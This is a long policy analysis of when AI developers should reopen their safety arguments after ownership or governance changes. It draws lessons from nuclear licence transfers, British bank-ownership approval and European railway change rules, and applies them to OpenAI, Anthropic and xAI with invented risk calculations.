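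So a change of owner is a good reason to check a safety argument but poor evidence that the argument has failed. Some buyers protect what they have paid for, as with the reactors, and others cut corners, as with the nursing homes.

### Why reactors and nursing homes had different results

In a summary of the nuclear study, Hausman (2014) suggests that the new owners improved maintenance because accidents were expensive for them. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so its owner makes large operating profits while it runs and loses them when it stops. This explanation depends on a regulator that can shut an unsafe plant, because without one an owner might keep a faulty reactor running for the same profits.

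The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is also well placed to notice problems early. According to GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, the NRC keeps full-time inspectors at every plant and collects quarterly figures on things like unplanned shutdowns. If a plant's results worsen, the NRC inspects it more, and the plant has to pay for the extra inspections.

A nursing home has weaker reasons to protect its patients. Families can't easily judge the care, and the death of a frail resident rarely looks like a failure by the home. Constantine Yannelis, one of the nursing home researchers, said in Quartz's *Nursing homes owned by private equity have higher death rates* that "the incentive structure is misaligned". Profit margins are only 1% to 2% a year, so a buyer who wants a high return has to find it elsewhere. According to figures that the Private Equity Stakeholder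 Project, a campaign group, took from the researchers' 2021 draft, a home's interest payments rose by about 325% after a buyout and its lease payments by 75%, while its cash fell by 38%. A home with those bills has less money for nurses, and Gupta and colleagues found that staffing and compliance with care standards declined.

AI developers resemble reactors in some respects and nursing homes in others.

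| | US reactors after a sale | Nursing homes after a buyout | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How visible failures are | Shutdowns and fires are obvious. | Poor care is hard to tell from old age. | Customers notice a bad product, but not weaker monitoring of internal use. |
| What a regulator can do | Close the plant | Inspect periodically, fine the home or cut off public money | Sue, or seek penalties for breaking a published framework |
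| How the owner earns a return | By keeping the reactor running | Partly from fees, rent and resale | From growth, which rewards early releases |

Whoever owns it, an AI developer therefore has a commercial reason to prevent failures that customers would notice, but less reason to pay for monitoring or for tests of whether a model would sabotage research.

The profit motive does not fully protect safety at a reactor. Hausman points out that the owner of a nuclear plant does not bear the full cost of a catastrophe, because the law limits its liability. Nor does any company that could cause more damage than it is worth, which could include an AI developer. Hausman also warns that an owner who expects to close a plant soon may skip repairs, since it has no future profits to protect. GAO reports that 13 US reactors have shut since 2013, eight of them in competitive markets. A developer that is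 running out of money, or whose buyer wants its staff and plans to retire its models, is in a similar position to the owner of a plant about to close.

The country matters as well. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) extended the research on reactors to 38 countries and found that market reforms were associated with large gains in reliability in the United States and Canada but modest gains or none elsewhere. Although this result concerns reliability rather than safety, it is a reason not to apply a finding about one set of owners, under one regulator, to an industry that has neither.

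The period just after a change may be the most dangerous. A 2001 study for the NRC looked at US airlines, US railways and British nuclear power after deregulation. It found no widespread safety lapses, and the long-term safety records of the airlines and railways improved, according to edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger*. But Vicki Bier, one of the researchers, said rapid change could create safety problems during the transition. The researchers noted pressures including mergers, staff cuts and greater use of contractors, according to the nuclear policy blog Nuke Power Talk (2017). A ten-year average could hide a bad first year, so a developer should check a new owner's effect on safety without waiting for long-term figures.

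### What the NRC examines when a reactor changes hands

Nobody may transfer a US reactor licence without the written consent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The regulation, 10 CFR 50.80 (eCFR, *Transfer of licenses*), covers both direct and indirect transfers. In a direct transfer, a new company takes over the licence, for instance by buying the plant. In an indirect transfer, the same company keeps the licence but control of that company changes, for instance through the creation of a new parent company.

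An applicant for a reactor license transfer must explain the deal and its purpose, and show that the new holder is qualified. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) consents if it finds that the new holder is qualified and the transfer is lawful. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Reactor License Transfers* describes what its staff look at.

| Subject | What the NRC does |
|---|---|
| Technical ability | It checks whether the new owner has the expertise to run the plant. The depth depends on how much the staff and organisation will change. |
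| Money to operate | It compares expected revenue with five years of projected costs, unless the new owner counts as an electric utility. |
| Money to dismantle the plant | It checks that the owner will have enough. |
| Foreign control | It checks who will make decisions about safety. |
| Insurance | It confirms that cover for accidents is in place. |
| Effect on competition | The law requires no review once the plant is operating. |
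| The reactor's design and safety analysis | The regulation does not ask the applicant to submit these again, though the NRC can request more information. |

When only the parent company changes, in what is called an indirect transfer, technical ability is generally not an issue, because the same company still runs the plant with the same people. The NRC then looks mainly at money and at who has authority over safety. It reviewed more than 115 applications between 1999 and early 2020, and fully re-examining each reactor would have been a huge and mostly pointless task.

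The NRC can keep its review of a transfer narrow partly because it continues to monitor the plant afterwards. GAO found that the NRC does not regularly examine an owner's finances after the transfer. NRC officials told GAO that inspections and performance figures are better signs of trouble, and that skimping on safety equipment would probably show up in those figures. This is reasonable for reactors, because they have many small, countable faults before a large one.

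Under the eCFR's rules on hearings, the NRC also posts each application on its website, and outsiders can ask for a hearing. According to the NRC, owners must say whether they are considering significant changes to a plant's organisation or funding. A buyer of an AI developer could say before the deal closes whether it is considering such changes to the safety team, and reviewers could check its answer a year later.

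### Calvert Cliffs 3, the reactor with the wrong owner

In July 2007 UniStar applied to build a third reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. Constellation, an American company, and EDF, a French one, each owned half of it. World Nuclear News' *Ownership issues block Unistar licence* reports that Constellation gave up on the project because of the cost of federal loan guarantees, and that EDF bought Constellation's half in October 2010. EDF, which was 85% owned by the French government, then owned all of UniStar.

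US law at the time banned the NRC from licensing a reactor to an applicant under foreign ownership, control or domination. The NRC applied the ban if a foreign interest had the power to direct the applicant's decisions, even if it never used that power. UniStar offered a "negation action plan", a set of arrangements to keep EDF out of safety decisions, but NRC staff found that it did not solve the problem, according to Earth Track's *NRC*. On 30 August 2012 the NRC's licensing board ruled UniStar ineligible and gave it 60 days to find an American partner, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The commissioners upheld the refusal in March 2013, according to The Washington Times (2013).

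A similar plan had worked before. British Energy owned half of AmerGen, which bought a reactor at Three Mile Island in 1999. The American owner of the other half kept control of safety decisions, and only US citizens could make them. UniStar had no second owner who could do this. Arrangements that keep an owner out of safety decisions need someone whom that owner can't dismiss, which OpenAI's overlapping boards also lack.

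Calvert Cliffs 3 shows that a change of owner can end a project even when the reactor design stays the same. It is a poor example of a regulator catching a safety problem. EDF had ample expertise, since it ran France's reactors and had bought several in Britain in 2009. The ban used nationality as a proxy for risks to national security and safety, and it left the NRC little room to decide that this owner posed none. The project was also in financial trouble before the ruling, so it might have failed anyway.

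The United States has since changed the rule. NRC staff drafted a more flexible test after 2013, but the NRC never adopted it, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Congress then passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024. NRC's *Exceptions From Foreign Ownership, Control, or Domination* (2026), in force since 7 July, lifts the ban for owners from 37 countries if the NRC finds that a licence would not harm national security or public health and safety. Nearly all of those countries are OECD members, as France is, so French ownership alone would probably no longer stop UniStar.

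A fixed rule is useful for deciding when to review a new owner, because nobody can argue that the deal is too friendly to need a review. It is much less useful for deciding what the review should conclude. An AI developer would repeat the American mistake if its safety framework said "no model may be released under a foreign parent". It would avoid that mistake by requiring a new check whenever it gets a new parent company.

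### How Britain approves the owners of banks and insurers

British financial regulators face a problem more like the one AI poses, since a bank can look healthy for years while its owners make it riskier. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, anyone who decides to acquire control of a bank or insurer must first notify the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises these firms, and get its approval. Control means holding at least 10% of the shares or votes, or a smaller stake that gives significant influence over management. The buyer needs approval again before reaching 20%, 30% and 50%, so approval for a small stake doesn't allow a gradual takeover.

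The regulator has 60 working days (about twelve weeks) to assess a complete notice. It can pause this period once, usually for up to 20 working days, while it waits for more information. It can approve the purchase, approve it with conditions or object. If it does nothing before the deadline, the law treats the purchase as approved. Under the NRC's rule, by contrast, a reactor licence cannot be transferred until the NRC consents. Britain's rule protects buyers from endless delay, but an overworked regulator could let a bad owner through by missing the deadline.

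The regulator can object only on the grounds listed in the Act or because the buyer has provided incomplete information. Most of the grounds have a fairly direct equivalent for an AI developer.

| What the British regulator assesses | A similar question about an AI developer |
|---|---|
| The buyer's reputation | Has the buyer kept safety commitments at companies it already owns? |
| The reputation, knowledge, skills and experience of those who will run the firm | Do the new managers understand the risks of advanced models? |
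| The buyer's financial soundness | Can the buyer pay for monitoring, and for a release that slips by six months? |
| Whether the firm will still meet its regulatory requirements | Can the developer still do what its safety framework promises? |
| Whether the structure of the new group allows effective supervision | Can outsiders tell who in the new group decides on releases? |
| Any suspicion of money laundering or terrorist financing | Might the buyer want the models for a harmful purpose? |

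The regulator must ignore the economic needs of the market, so it can't approve a buyer on the grounds that the country would benefit from another large insurer. A reviewer of an AI developer would need a similar rule against accepting a weak owner on the grounds that a rival country might otherwise take the lead.

Buying control of a bank without approval is a crime, and the regulator can suspend the voting rights on the shares. Suspension is well targeted because it removes the buyer's influence without closing the bank or forcing an immediate sale.

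The approval process for buyers of banks also has a gap, since it doesn't cover what the banks themselves buy. In 2007 the Royal Bank of Scotland led a consortium that bought much of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. The purchase left it short of capital, and the British government rescued it the next year. The Financial Services Authority, the regulator at the time, reported in 2011 that the rules had not required it to approve the deal, and recommended that banks should need approval for major purchases. A trigger for reviewing an AI developer's safety arguments can have the same gap. One that covered only the sale of xAI would have missed its purchase of X in 2025.

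### What carries over to AI developers

The most useful thing to copy is the definition of the event that triggers a review. Both the British banking rules and the US nuclear rules cover the power a deal creates, including power held through a parent company, whether or not the new owner uses it. A deal like SpaceX's purchase of xAI, which put a new parent above the company, would have needed approval at a British bank and probably at the holder of a US reactor licence. The British test also counts non-voting shares, so it would cover an investor like Google or Amazon at Anthropic once its stake reached 10%.

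Neither test would have covered OpenAI's board crisis, because no large block of shares changed hands. Britain has a separate rule for changes in leadership, under which a bank's chief executive, chair and other senior managers need regulators' approval before they start. A supplier that rents computers to a developer wouldn't count as an owner under the British share thresholds, however much influence the contract gave it.

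The NRC's narrow review is harder to apply to AI developers. The NRC can leave a reactor's safety analysis alone when ownership changes because the same reactor will run for decades and inspectors remain on site. Leading AI developers release new models every few months, so a new owner will soon be responsible for a system that nobody had tested at the time of the sale.

Regulators can also make a buyer wait, because they can withhold a licence or an approval. Advanced AI developers need no such licence. Governments can review a purchase and block it if it threatens competition or national security, but those reviews are not designed to establish whether the developer's models will remain safe. OpenAI must give the Attorney General of California 21 days' notice of certain changes, but the Attorney General cannot veto them. A developer could make a safety review a condition of its own sale,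 but the buyer and seller would both want the deal to close and could usually agree to drop the condition.

AI developers also publish no record of failures. Researchers could study the reactor sales because the NRC had counted shutdowns, fires and radiation doses for years beforehand, both at the plants that changed hands and at those that did not. Some of the figures AI developers would need are fairly obvious, such as incidents in testing, the share of internal use that monitors cover, and the time it takes to patch a new way around the filters. The nursing home research suggests also counting the people who do safety work, since staffing fell there along with the quality of care. A developer has to start counting well before any sale so that it can compare figures from before and after.

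## Deciding how much of the safety argument to reopen

No regulator tells an AI developer how much of its safety argument to reopen after a corporate event, so the developer has to decide. It should write the procedure for making that decision, as well as the register, before any such event.

### Four possible outcomes

| Outcome | When it fits | What happens to releases |
|---|---|---|
| Record the event | Every governance premise is as well supported as before. | They continue. |
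| Analyse its impact | A premise may have changed, or nobody knows yet which claims depend on it. | They continue until a fixed deadline, such as two weeks. |
| Re-examine the affected claims | A premise has changed or turned out to be false, and the developer knows which claims depend on it. | Releases that need those claims wait. Others continue. |
| Reopen the whole argument | The conclusion fails without the affected claims, or nobody can say who has authority over releases. | No new models, wider access or looser safeguards until the review is over. |

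Four questions lead to one of these outcomes:

1. Did the event change a premise in the register, or show that one was already false? If it clearly did neither, record the event and the reason.
2. Which claims depend on that premise? If the answer is unclear, analyse the impact.
3. Is the change significant enough to put those claims in doubt? If not, record the event.
4. Would the model still be safe enough if those claims were false? If so, re-examine only those claims. If not, reopen the whole argument.

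Suppose a model could help someone make a known biological weapon if nothing blocked the requests. If a new owner can loosen the model's filters at will, the developer has to reopen the whole safety argument, because little else prevents the misuse. If the model were too weak to help with weapons, the owner's power over the filters would put only a minor claim in doubt.

If the deadline for an impact analysis passes without an answer, the developer should move to the stricter outcome. Otherwise, anyone could avoid a review by delaying documents. The limits on releases also need an exemption for security fixes and better filters, since blocking those would make existing products less safe.

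Other rules also scale the response to the change. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code on AI safety run quick tests throughout a model's life and a full assessment when the results show that one is needed. They don't have to repeat the parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025).

### How European railways judge a change

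Braben and Morris point out in *Organisational Change* that hazardous industries have well-established systems for reviewing changes to plant and equipment. Systems for reviewing organisational changes are much less common, although such changes can affect safety just as much. European railways have one procedure for both kinds of change.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) covers technical, operational and organisational changes to railways. Whoever proposes the change, often a train operator or the company that manages the tracks, first asks whether it affects safety. If it does, the proposer uses six criteria to judge whether the change is significant. A significant change needs a formal risk assessment, which an independent body checks. For any other change, the proposer only has to keep a record that justifies the decision.

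Britain kept the regulation after leaving the EU. The Office of Rail and Road's *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2024), the British regulator's guidance, gives an example of an organisational change that could be significant, in which a railway replaces many detailed standards with a few principles and relies on trained staff to apply them. xAI did something similar in June 2026, when it dropped its numerical limits and kept only its own judgement of whether a risk is acceptable.

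All six criteria can be adapted to corporate events.

| Criterion | On a railway | For a corporate event |
|---|---|---|
| Failure consequence | The worst credible result if the changed system fails, allowing for safety barriers outside it | If the changed power failed when someone needed it, what is the worst the model could do, allowing for safeguards the event did not touch? |
| Novelty | What is new to the industry or to this organisation | Has this developer, or any other, worked under such an arrangement before? |
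| Complexity | How complicated the change is | How many people, boards and contracts now have to work together to stop a release? |
| Monitoring | Inability to follow the effects of the change and step in | Would anyone notice that the power had weakened before they needed it? |
| Reversibility | Inability to return to the old system | Who would have to agree to undo the change, and would they lose by it? |
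| Additionality | Other recent changes that seemed insignificant individually | What else has changed since the last full review of the safety argument? |

The regulation sets no weights or thresholds for the criteria. The Office of Rail and Road suggests starting with additionality, because it determines which changes the proposer has to judge together. The proposer then uses novelty and complexity to judge how unpredictable the result is, and considers that alongside the consequence of failure. The change is significant if both are high and not significant if both are low. For cases in between, the proposer decides based on monitoring and reversibility.

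Additionality is probably the most useful criterion for AI developers, because control of a company can shift through many small steps. Under the British guidance, the proposer assesses a change together with those made since it last carried out the full risk process, and may not split a significant change into smaller ones to avoid that process. A developer could likewise consider all the changes since its last full review. If it has replaced one director every few months, it should judge the replacements as one change to the board.

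Reversibility should be interpreted broadly. Engineers can rarely put a railway back as it was, so the Office of Rail and Road asks whether the proposer could step in soon enough to prevent harm. Some corporate changes are easy to reverse only on paper. For example, a board can quickly restore a safety team's budget, but the people who left may not come back.

According to the same guidance, installing monitoring equipment is not enough unless staff have procedures for responding to its warnings. Similarly, a whistleblower hotline helps only if whoever answers it can get a release delayed.

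Railways consider only organisational changes that could affect operations or maintenance. An AI developer should apply this test broadly, because a new owner may leave every procedure unchanged on the first day but still have gained the power to change them all.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a committee can halt a developer's releases. To stop a dangerous one, the committee must receive a warning and act on it, and the company must obey. A new owner then replaces some of the committee's members and the manager who reports to them. The numbers below are invented.

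| Step | Chance before the event | Chance after the event |
|---|---|---|
| The warning reaches the committee. | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| The committee acts. | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| The company obeys. | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| All three happen. | 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.81 | 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.58 |

The chance that a dangerous release goes ahead more than doubled, from 0.19 to 0.42. A reviewer who looked at each of the other three chances separately might not worry, because none fell by more than 0.15.

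The effect on overall risk depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous in the first place. Suppose the developer accepts at most a 1% chance of releasing a dangerous model.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Chance of a dangerous release before the event | After the event |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.38% | 0.85% |
| 4% | 0.75% | 1.70% |

If the chance that the model is dangerous is 2%, the risk stays within the limit. The developer should re-examine the claims about the committee, but the argument's conclusion still holds for now. If the chance is 4%, the risk exceeds the limit and the developer has to reopen the whole argument. With the old committee, the risk would have stayed within the limit up to a chance of about 5.3%, but with the new one it does so only up to about 2.4%.

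This is why the same corporate event matters more as models become more capable. In this example, the event adds risk equal to about a quarter of the chance that the model is dangerous. For a weak model with a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, it adds roughly 0.02 percentage points, which hardly matters. For a model with a 4% chance, it adds almost one percentage point. The calculation leaves out the greater harm that more capable models can do when something goes wrong.

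A developer that has judged an event's effect to be small should therefore reconsider the event when it writes the safety argument for its next model, even if nothing about the company has changed since.

No developer knows these probabilities to two decimal places, so the calculation is more useful for showing how several modest losses combine and how much margin is left than for producing a figure to publish.

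### When one event affects every step

Multiplying the three chances is correct if each one is estimated assuming the previous step succeeded. People usually estimate them separately, as though they were independent, which can mislead when one event affects all three. A reviewer might notice that warnings now travel more slowly and lower the first chance to 0.80, but leave the other two unchanged. The result would be 0.68 instead of 0.58.

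A subtler error arises when nobody knows what the new owner is like. Suppose the owner is equally likely to respect the committee or resent it.

| | Respectful owner | Resentful owner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warning reaches the committee. | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| The committee acts. | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| The company obeys. | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| All three happen. | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.60 |

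The averages for the three steps match the figures after the event. Multiplying them gives 0.58, which is slightly too pessimistic because the true average is 0.60. Using a single figure is a more serious problem because it hides the difference between the two owners. If the model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, the risk is 0.38% under the respectful owner and 1.23% under the resentful one. A developer that calculated 0.85% would conclude that it was within its 1% limit, although it had an even chance of exceeding it.

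The developer would do better to find out what kind of owner it has, for instance by asking how safety staff fared at the owner's other companies. The answer would also apply to every later release, because an owner's resentment does not vary at random from one release to the next.

Counting on backup safeguards can make the error worse. Suppose a monitoring team would normally catch half of the dangerous releases that the committee missed. An owner who ignores the committee will probably cut the monitoring team too, and the team would then catch fewer of those releases. Halving the risk estimate to account for the team would therefore probably make it too low.

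### OpenAI in 2023 and 2025

OpenAI's five-day board crisis in 2023 justified briefly reopening the whole safety argument. For much of that time, nobody could say who had authority over releases, which is enough to call for the strictest outcome, a freeze on new releases, however weak the model. The models of 2023 were too weak to cause a catastrophe, so the consequence of failure was low, but a five-day freeze would also have done very little harm.

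Once the new board was in place on 21 November, OpenAI could have scaled back to re-examining the claims that relied on directors hearing about releases or overruling management, including those behind past releases.

OpenAI's 2025 restructuring was clearly significant by the railway criteria, because the structure was new to the company and complicated, important parts of it were unpublished, and some of the changes would be very hard to reverse. But almost the same group of directors stayed in charge, the tests of the models were as good as before, and the Safety and Security Committee kept its power to halt a public release. OpenAI could therefore keep most of its argument, but it had to re-examine from scratch any claim that relied on the nonprofit giving managers direct orders, on investors being unable to remove a director, or on the committee's power extending to training and internal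 testing.

OpenAI had planned the restructuring for many months, so it could have done this work before the change took effect, without delaying a release. A review done while lawyers are still drafting the deal is also more likely to influence its terms.

The question about internal testing became more urgent in August 2026, when OpenAI determined, according to Axios, that its coming Astra system might have reached a critical level of cybersecurity capability. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model at that level needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. The committee's power over internal work might have been a side issue in October 2025, but less than a year later the argument for developing Astra depended on someone having that power. OpenAI should then have re-examined how the restructuring affected the committee's power, although the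 company's legal structure had not changed in the meantime.

### Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic's case shows why additionality matters, because many of its changes in 2026 look manageable individually.

| Event | Outcome on its own | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its promise to keep risk acceptable whatever its rivals do. | Re-examine the affected claims | Any claim that cited the promise has lost its support. |
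| Several trustees leave. | Analyse its impact | The Trust's powers stay the same, but different people hold them. |
| A director chosen by the Trust resigns, and the seat stays empty for months. | Re-examine the affected claims | The Trust's directors no longer outnumber the others. |
| One Class T share replaces 1,000. | Record the event, once a lawyer has checked the wording | The single share elects the same directors. |
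| The co-founders receive 50.1% of general votes. | Analyse its impact | Their power to end the Trust depends on terms that are still unconfirmed. |

Together, these changes affect one important claim, that people independent of management could stop a reckless release and keep it stopped. Anthropic should re-examine every claim that relies on the Trust, even where each change alone would have justified only an analysis.

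The developer did not need to reopen the whole safety argument for its July models because, on METR's reading, that argument rested mainly on what the models could not do. If the safety argument for the next model rests mostly on monitoring and mitigation, the same events would justify reopening the whole argument.

If the board and the Trust must approve a risk report themselves because it relies heavily on a comparison with rivals, that report would be an exception even for a weaker model. Their independence is then part of the reason for going ahead, so an empty seat or a new way to overrule the Trust puts the approval in doubt.

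### xAI's mergers

When xAI gave up its benefit corporation status in 2024, it had no published safety argument, so recording the event was enough. The merger with X needed an impact analysis, which should have added xAI's access to public conversations on X to the register.

The merger with SpaceX put another board and another group of shareholders above xAI, so xAI needed to re-examine its claims about security, the money available for safety work, and oversight by the parent company. Some of these claims may be stronger under SpaceX. When xAI dropped its numerical limits in June, it should also have re-examined any release that relied on them. It only needed to record the later name changes.

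These outcomes are milder than OpenAI's in 2023 because xAI's frameworks named nobody who could refuse a release that Musk wanted, so neither merger could take that power away. They don't show that xAI was better governed, since the procedure measures how much an event has changed an argument, not how good the argument was. An argument that never credibly identified who could stop a release needs rewriting whether or not anyone buys the company.

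### Changes that appear to be improvements

Events that strengthen oversight should not be exempt, because almost every company presents its reorganisation as an improvement and the exemption would cover nearly everything. Improving one part of oversight can also weaken another. Suppose the developer in the numerical example replaces its committee's part-time members with stricter experts from outside the company. The chance that the committee acts rises from 0.90 to 0.95, but the experts know few of the staff, so the chance that a warning reaches them falls from 0.95 to 0.85. The overall chance of stopping a dangerous release drops from 0.81 to 0.77.

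The transition can also be risky. Britain is reorganising its railways around a new body, Great British Railways. The regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, expects the reform, if done well, to close long-standing gaps between organisations and speed up the response to safety problems (*GBR health and safety management system guiding principles*, 2026). It still wants a "controlled and proportionate transition", and its principles apply from the first day as well as in the long term. At an AI developer, the equivalent danger is that the old safety committee stops meeting before the new one has staff.

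In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. It also made regular briefings for the Trust a formal requirement. Both changes look helpful, but the Trust had not requested a review of the August report. Any older safety argument that assumed the Trust was well informed relied on briefings that management was then free to stop.

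A change that strengthens governance can require less review of the safety argument than one that weakens it. The developer can keep relying on whatever supported the argument before, as long as that is still in place. But it should not rely on a power the change creates, or remove an old safeguard because of that power, until somebody has shown that the power works.

### Fixed lists and case-by-case judgement

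The main AI safety rules in the EU, California and New York do not name a change of control or governance as a reason to review a model's safety. Under the EU code, developers update a model's report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that its safety justification has been materially undermined. Samwald and colleagues give examples such as new capabilities, new uses and serious incidents, but no corporate event. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lets each developer describe its own criteria for updating its framework. So does New York's RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026). From 1 January 2027, the New York law will also require large developers to renew a disclosure statement when ownership of a frontier model is transferred. According to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer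 disclosure* (2026), the statement covers names, addresses and owners and does not involve a safety review. A publicly traded company only has to list owners of 50% or more. Among developers' own frameworks, xAI's is broad enough to cover a new owner but leaves the reassessment optional. It is unconfirmed whether those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta name a change of control or governance as a trigger.

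A developer can fill this gap itself. The EU code requires developers to state in each model report the foreseeable conditions in which the safety justification would no longer hold. Anthropic could list "the Trust loses its right to elect most directors" as one of them, and the code would then require an updated report if that happened.

The argument for a fixed list of triggers is that nobody can claim a listed change is too minor to review. Without a list, the new managers after a takeover could easily conclude that the takeover was insignificant. A list also lets outsiders check whether a review should have taken place. However, the Office of Rail and Road considers it impossible to define significant organisational changes by type, because the same change can matter at one company and not at another. People may also design deals to avoid the listed triggers. A list that mentioned only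 mergers and share sales would not have covered Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff.

Judgement works better for unusual events, but the result depends on who is judging. On British railways, the proposer decides whether a change is significant, and the independent body that checks the risk assessment cannot question that decision. The regulator can inspect the records, and mainline operators summarise these decisions in a yearly safety report. An AI developer without such a regulator should let an outside reviewer challenge its decision that an event was insignificant.

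The best arrangement is to use a list to decide whether anyone has to look, and judgement to decide how far they go. Each of these events should lead to at least an impact analysis:

- A different person or group gains the power to choose or remove most of the directors.
- The developer gets a new parent company, or another legal entity takes over the models.
- The chief executive or the head of safety leaves.
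- Half the members of a board or oversight body change within a year.
- A seat that affects who can stop a release stays empty for more than a month.
- Someone amends a provision that the register cites.
- Most of a safety team leaves, or moves to another company.
- An investor or supplier gains the right to withhold money or computers if a release is late.

The trigger for losing half of a board's members within a year would have caught the departures that made Altman's 2023 dismissal possible, provided enough directors left in that time. The people who maintain the register should also be able to ask for an analysis of any change that is not on the list.

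### Keeping the review from becoming paperwork

A large company changes constantly. If every resignation and amended contract starts a review, staff will learn to write "no impact" without investigating, and they will do the same for a takeover. A procedure that regularly produces documents like the Nimrod safety case may be worse than no procedure, because directors can cite those documents as evidence that safety was reviewed.

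The objection is right about uniform reviews, where every event gets the same form and meeting. With four outcomes, most events should need only a few lines from one person. The developer can collect these each quarter and read them together, which is also the easiest way to notice small changes adding up. It can narrow a trigger that repeatedly prompts fruitless analyses, but a few of these are not a good reason to drop it. Takeovers, for example, are rare, and two weeks of analysis is a small burden compared with doubling the chance of a dangerous release.

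It also helps to change the form so that staff name the premise most likely to have changed and give evidence that it has not, rather than state whether the event affects safety. This takes a few more minutes, but it is hard to do without opening the register. If a company has replaced its chief executive and half its board in a year and the log contains only recorded events, an outside reviewer should read those entries first. The Office of Rail and Road likewise stresses documenting a decision that a change is not significant, because investigators may need to review the decision if the change later contributes to an accident.

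## Carrying out the reassessment and checking it

Once a developer decides that a corporate event calls for re-examining part or all of its safety argument, it has six jobs to do. The order matters because each job produces what the next one needs. Whoever runs the work should not have gained power from the event.

| Step | Evidence that would satisfy it | Evidence that would not |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the date and scope | A dated note, written before the review starts, listing the event, the models in use and the claims in doubt | A scope that shifts as results come in |
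| Gather the new legal documents | Complete signed texts, and a list of those the reviewer could not get | A press release, or a summary by the company's lawyers |
| Interview those who hold stopping powers | Separate interviews whose answers agree on who can stop what | One meeting with everybody in the room |
| Test those powers | A rehearsed halt, a dated record of past delays, and proof that the committee has its own staff and lawyers | An assurance that managers would obey |
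| Revise the affected claims | Old and new wording side by side, with a reason for each change | A covering note that the argument still holds |
| Publish the result | A dated public document that states what is still unknown and who reviewed it | An announcement that a review took place |

The date of the reassessment determines which documents apply. Anthropic amended its certificate in September 2026 and had to amend it again for its November listing, so a reviewer who had not fixed a date could easily have described rules that lasted only two months. If a premise turns out to have been false already, the reassessment also has to cover past releases.

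For each premise in the register, a lawyer then copies out the clause that now makes it true. If the clause is in a contract the reviewer may not see, whether the premise holds is unknown, and the claims that depend on it lose its support for now. As with secret supplier contracts, an outsider could read the contract and publish the few answers that matter, such as how much notice managers must give and who can end the agreement.

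Interviews should include staff below the board, because a committee's chair may believe that a halt takes effect immediately while the engineer who would carry it out believes it needs the product chief's approval. Interviewers should ask each of them the same questions with no manager present. Which releases are coming? What was the last bad test result you heard about, and when did you hear about it? Who would you call if you had to stop a release tonight, and what would that person do if the chief executive told them to ignore you?

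### Testing a power to stop a release

To rehearse a halt, the committee picks a minor release, such as a feature going to 1% of users, and orders a stop without warning the release team. An observer measures the time until no customer can use the feature, notes who tried to get the order reversed, and checks whether the stop also took effect on copies of the model that cloud partners run. Someone needs the authority to call off the drill if it breaks a service that people depend on.

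A drill can't show whether managers would obey an order that cost $2 billion in sales, because little money is at stake in a drill. Past delays are better evidence if the record includes the model, the length of the delay, the cost and any objections. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) requested two formal delays, but none of those details are public.

The reviewer can test the flow of information in a similar way, by picking three recent incidents from the engineers' logs and checking when the committee heard about each. Proof that the committee has its own staff and lawyers should include who pays them and who can dismiss them, because a committee whose only lawyer works for the company will depend on the people it may have to overrule for advice about the extent of its powers.

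After the tests, the developer keeps each affected claim with new support, weakens it, replaces it with evidence about the model, or deletes it. For example, "The board would withdraw the model if patching failed" might become "the safety committee can withdraw the model within a day, as it did in a drill in March", which is narrower and which a reader can check. The developer must then work out whether the argument's conclusion still follows, and which models already in use have safety arguments that relied on the old claim.

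### A worked request list

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain named eight topics for OpenAI to cover in its first annual report on its mission. These topics are also a good list of what to request when reassessing the 2025 restructuring. The last column lists what a reviewer would need before relying on each answer in a safety argument.

| Topic | What the campaigners asked for | What a reviewer would need |
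|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "safety and security" | The contract's wording | A clause that settles whether the SSC's approval right covers training and internal testing |
| Use of the SSC's powers | When and how it delayed models, its part in the decisions before the Hugging Face attack, whether it reviewed OpenAI's Pentagon contract, and the resolution that defines its authority | A dated list of its orders, with the managers' response to each |
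| Resources | Figures for the SSC's funding and staff, and its access to OpenAI's technology | Names of staff whom the company's managers cannot dismiss |
| Incidents | How OpenAI kept the SSC informed, and what the SSC did | The date of each incident beside the date the SSC heard of it |
| Dual loyalties | Cases in which directors' two duties conflicted, what they decided, and whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers | At least one case in which the Foundation's interest prevailed at a cost to the business |
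| Stop-and-assist | Whether OpenAI still stands by its Charter's promise to stop competing with a careful project that comes close to AGI first, and to help it | A named decision-maker, and a test for when the promise applies |
| Stock market listing | Whether the Foundation's control and the SSC's contract will survive it | The draft certificate, and the terms on which either side can end the contract |
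| Independence of directors | Which directors count as independent, by what standard, and who sits on the three committees reserved for them | Each director's business ties to OpenAI |

A reviewer who has a week should start with the contract's wording and the incident dates, to find out whether the SSC could have stopped the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack and whether it knew enough to try. The stop-and-assist promise is very important to OpenAI's mission, but it has little bearing on whether next month's model is safe.

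The campaigners wrote the list for an annual report, so it does not cover what Microsoft or other suppliers could do to OpenAI if it held back a model, or whether employees may speak to outside reviewers. They also ask OpenAI only to describe the SSC's powers, whereas a reassessment would test them.

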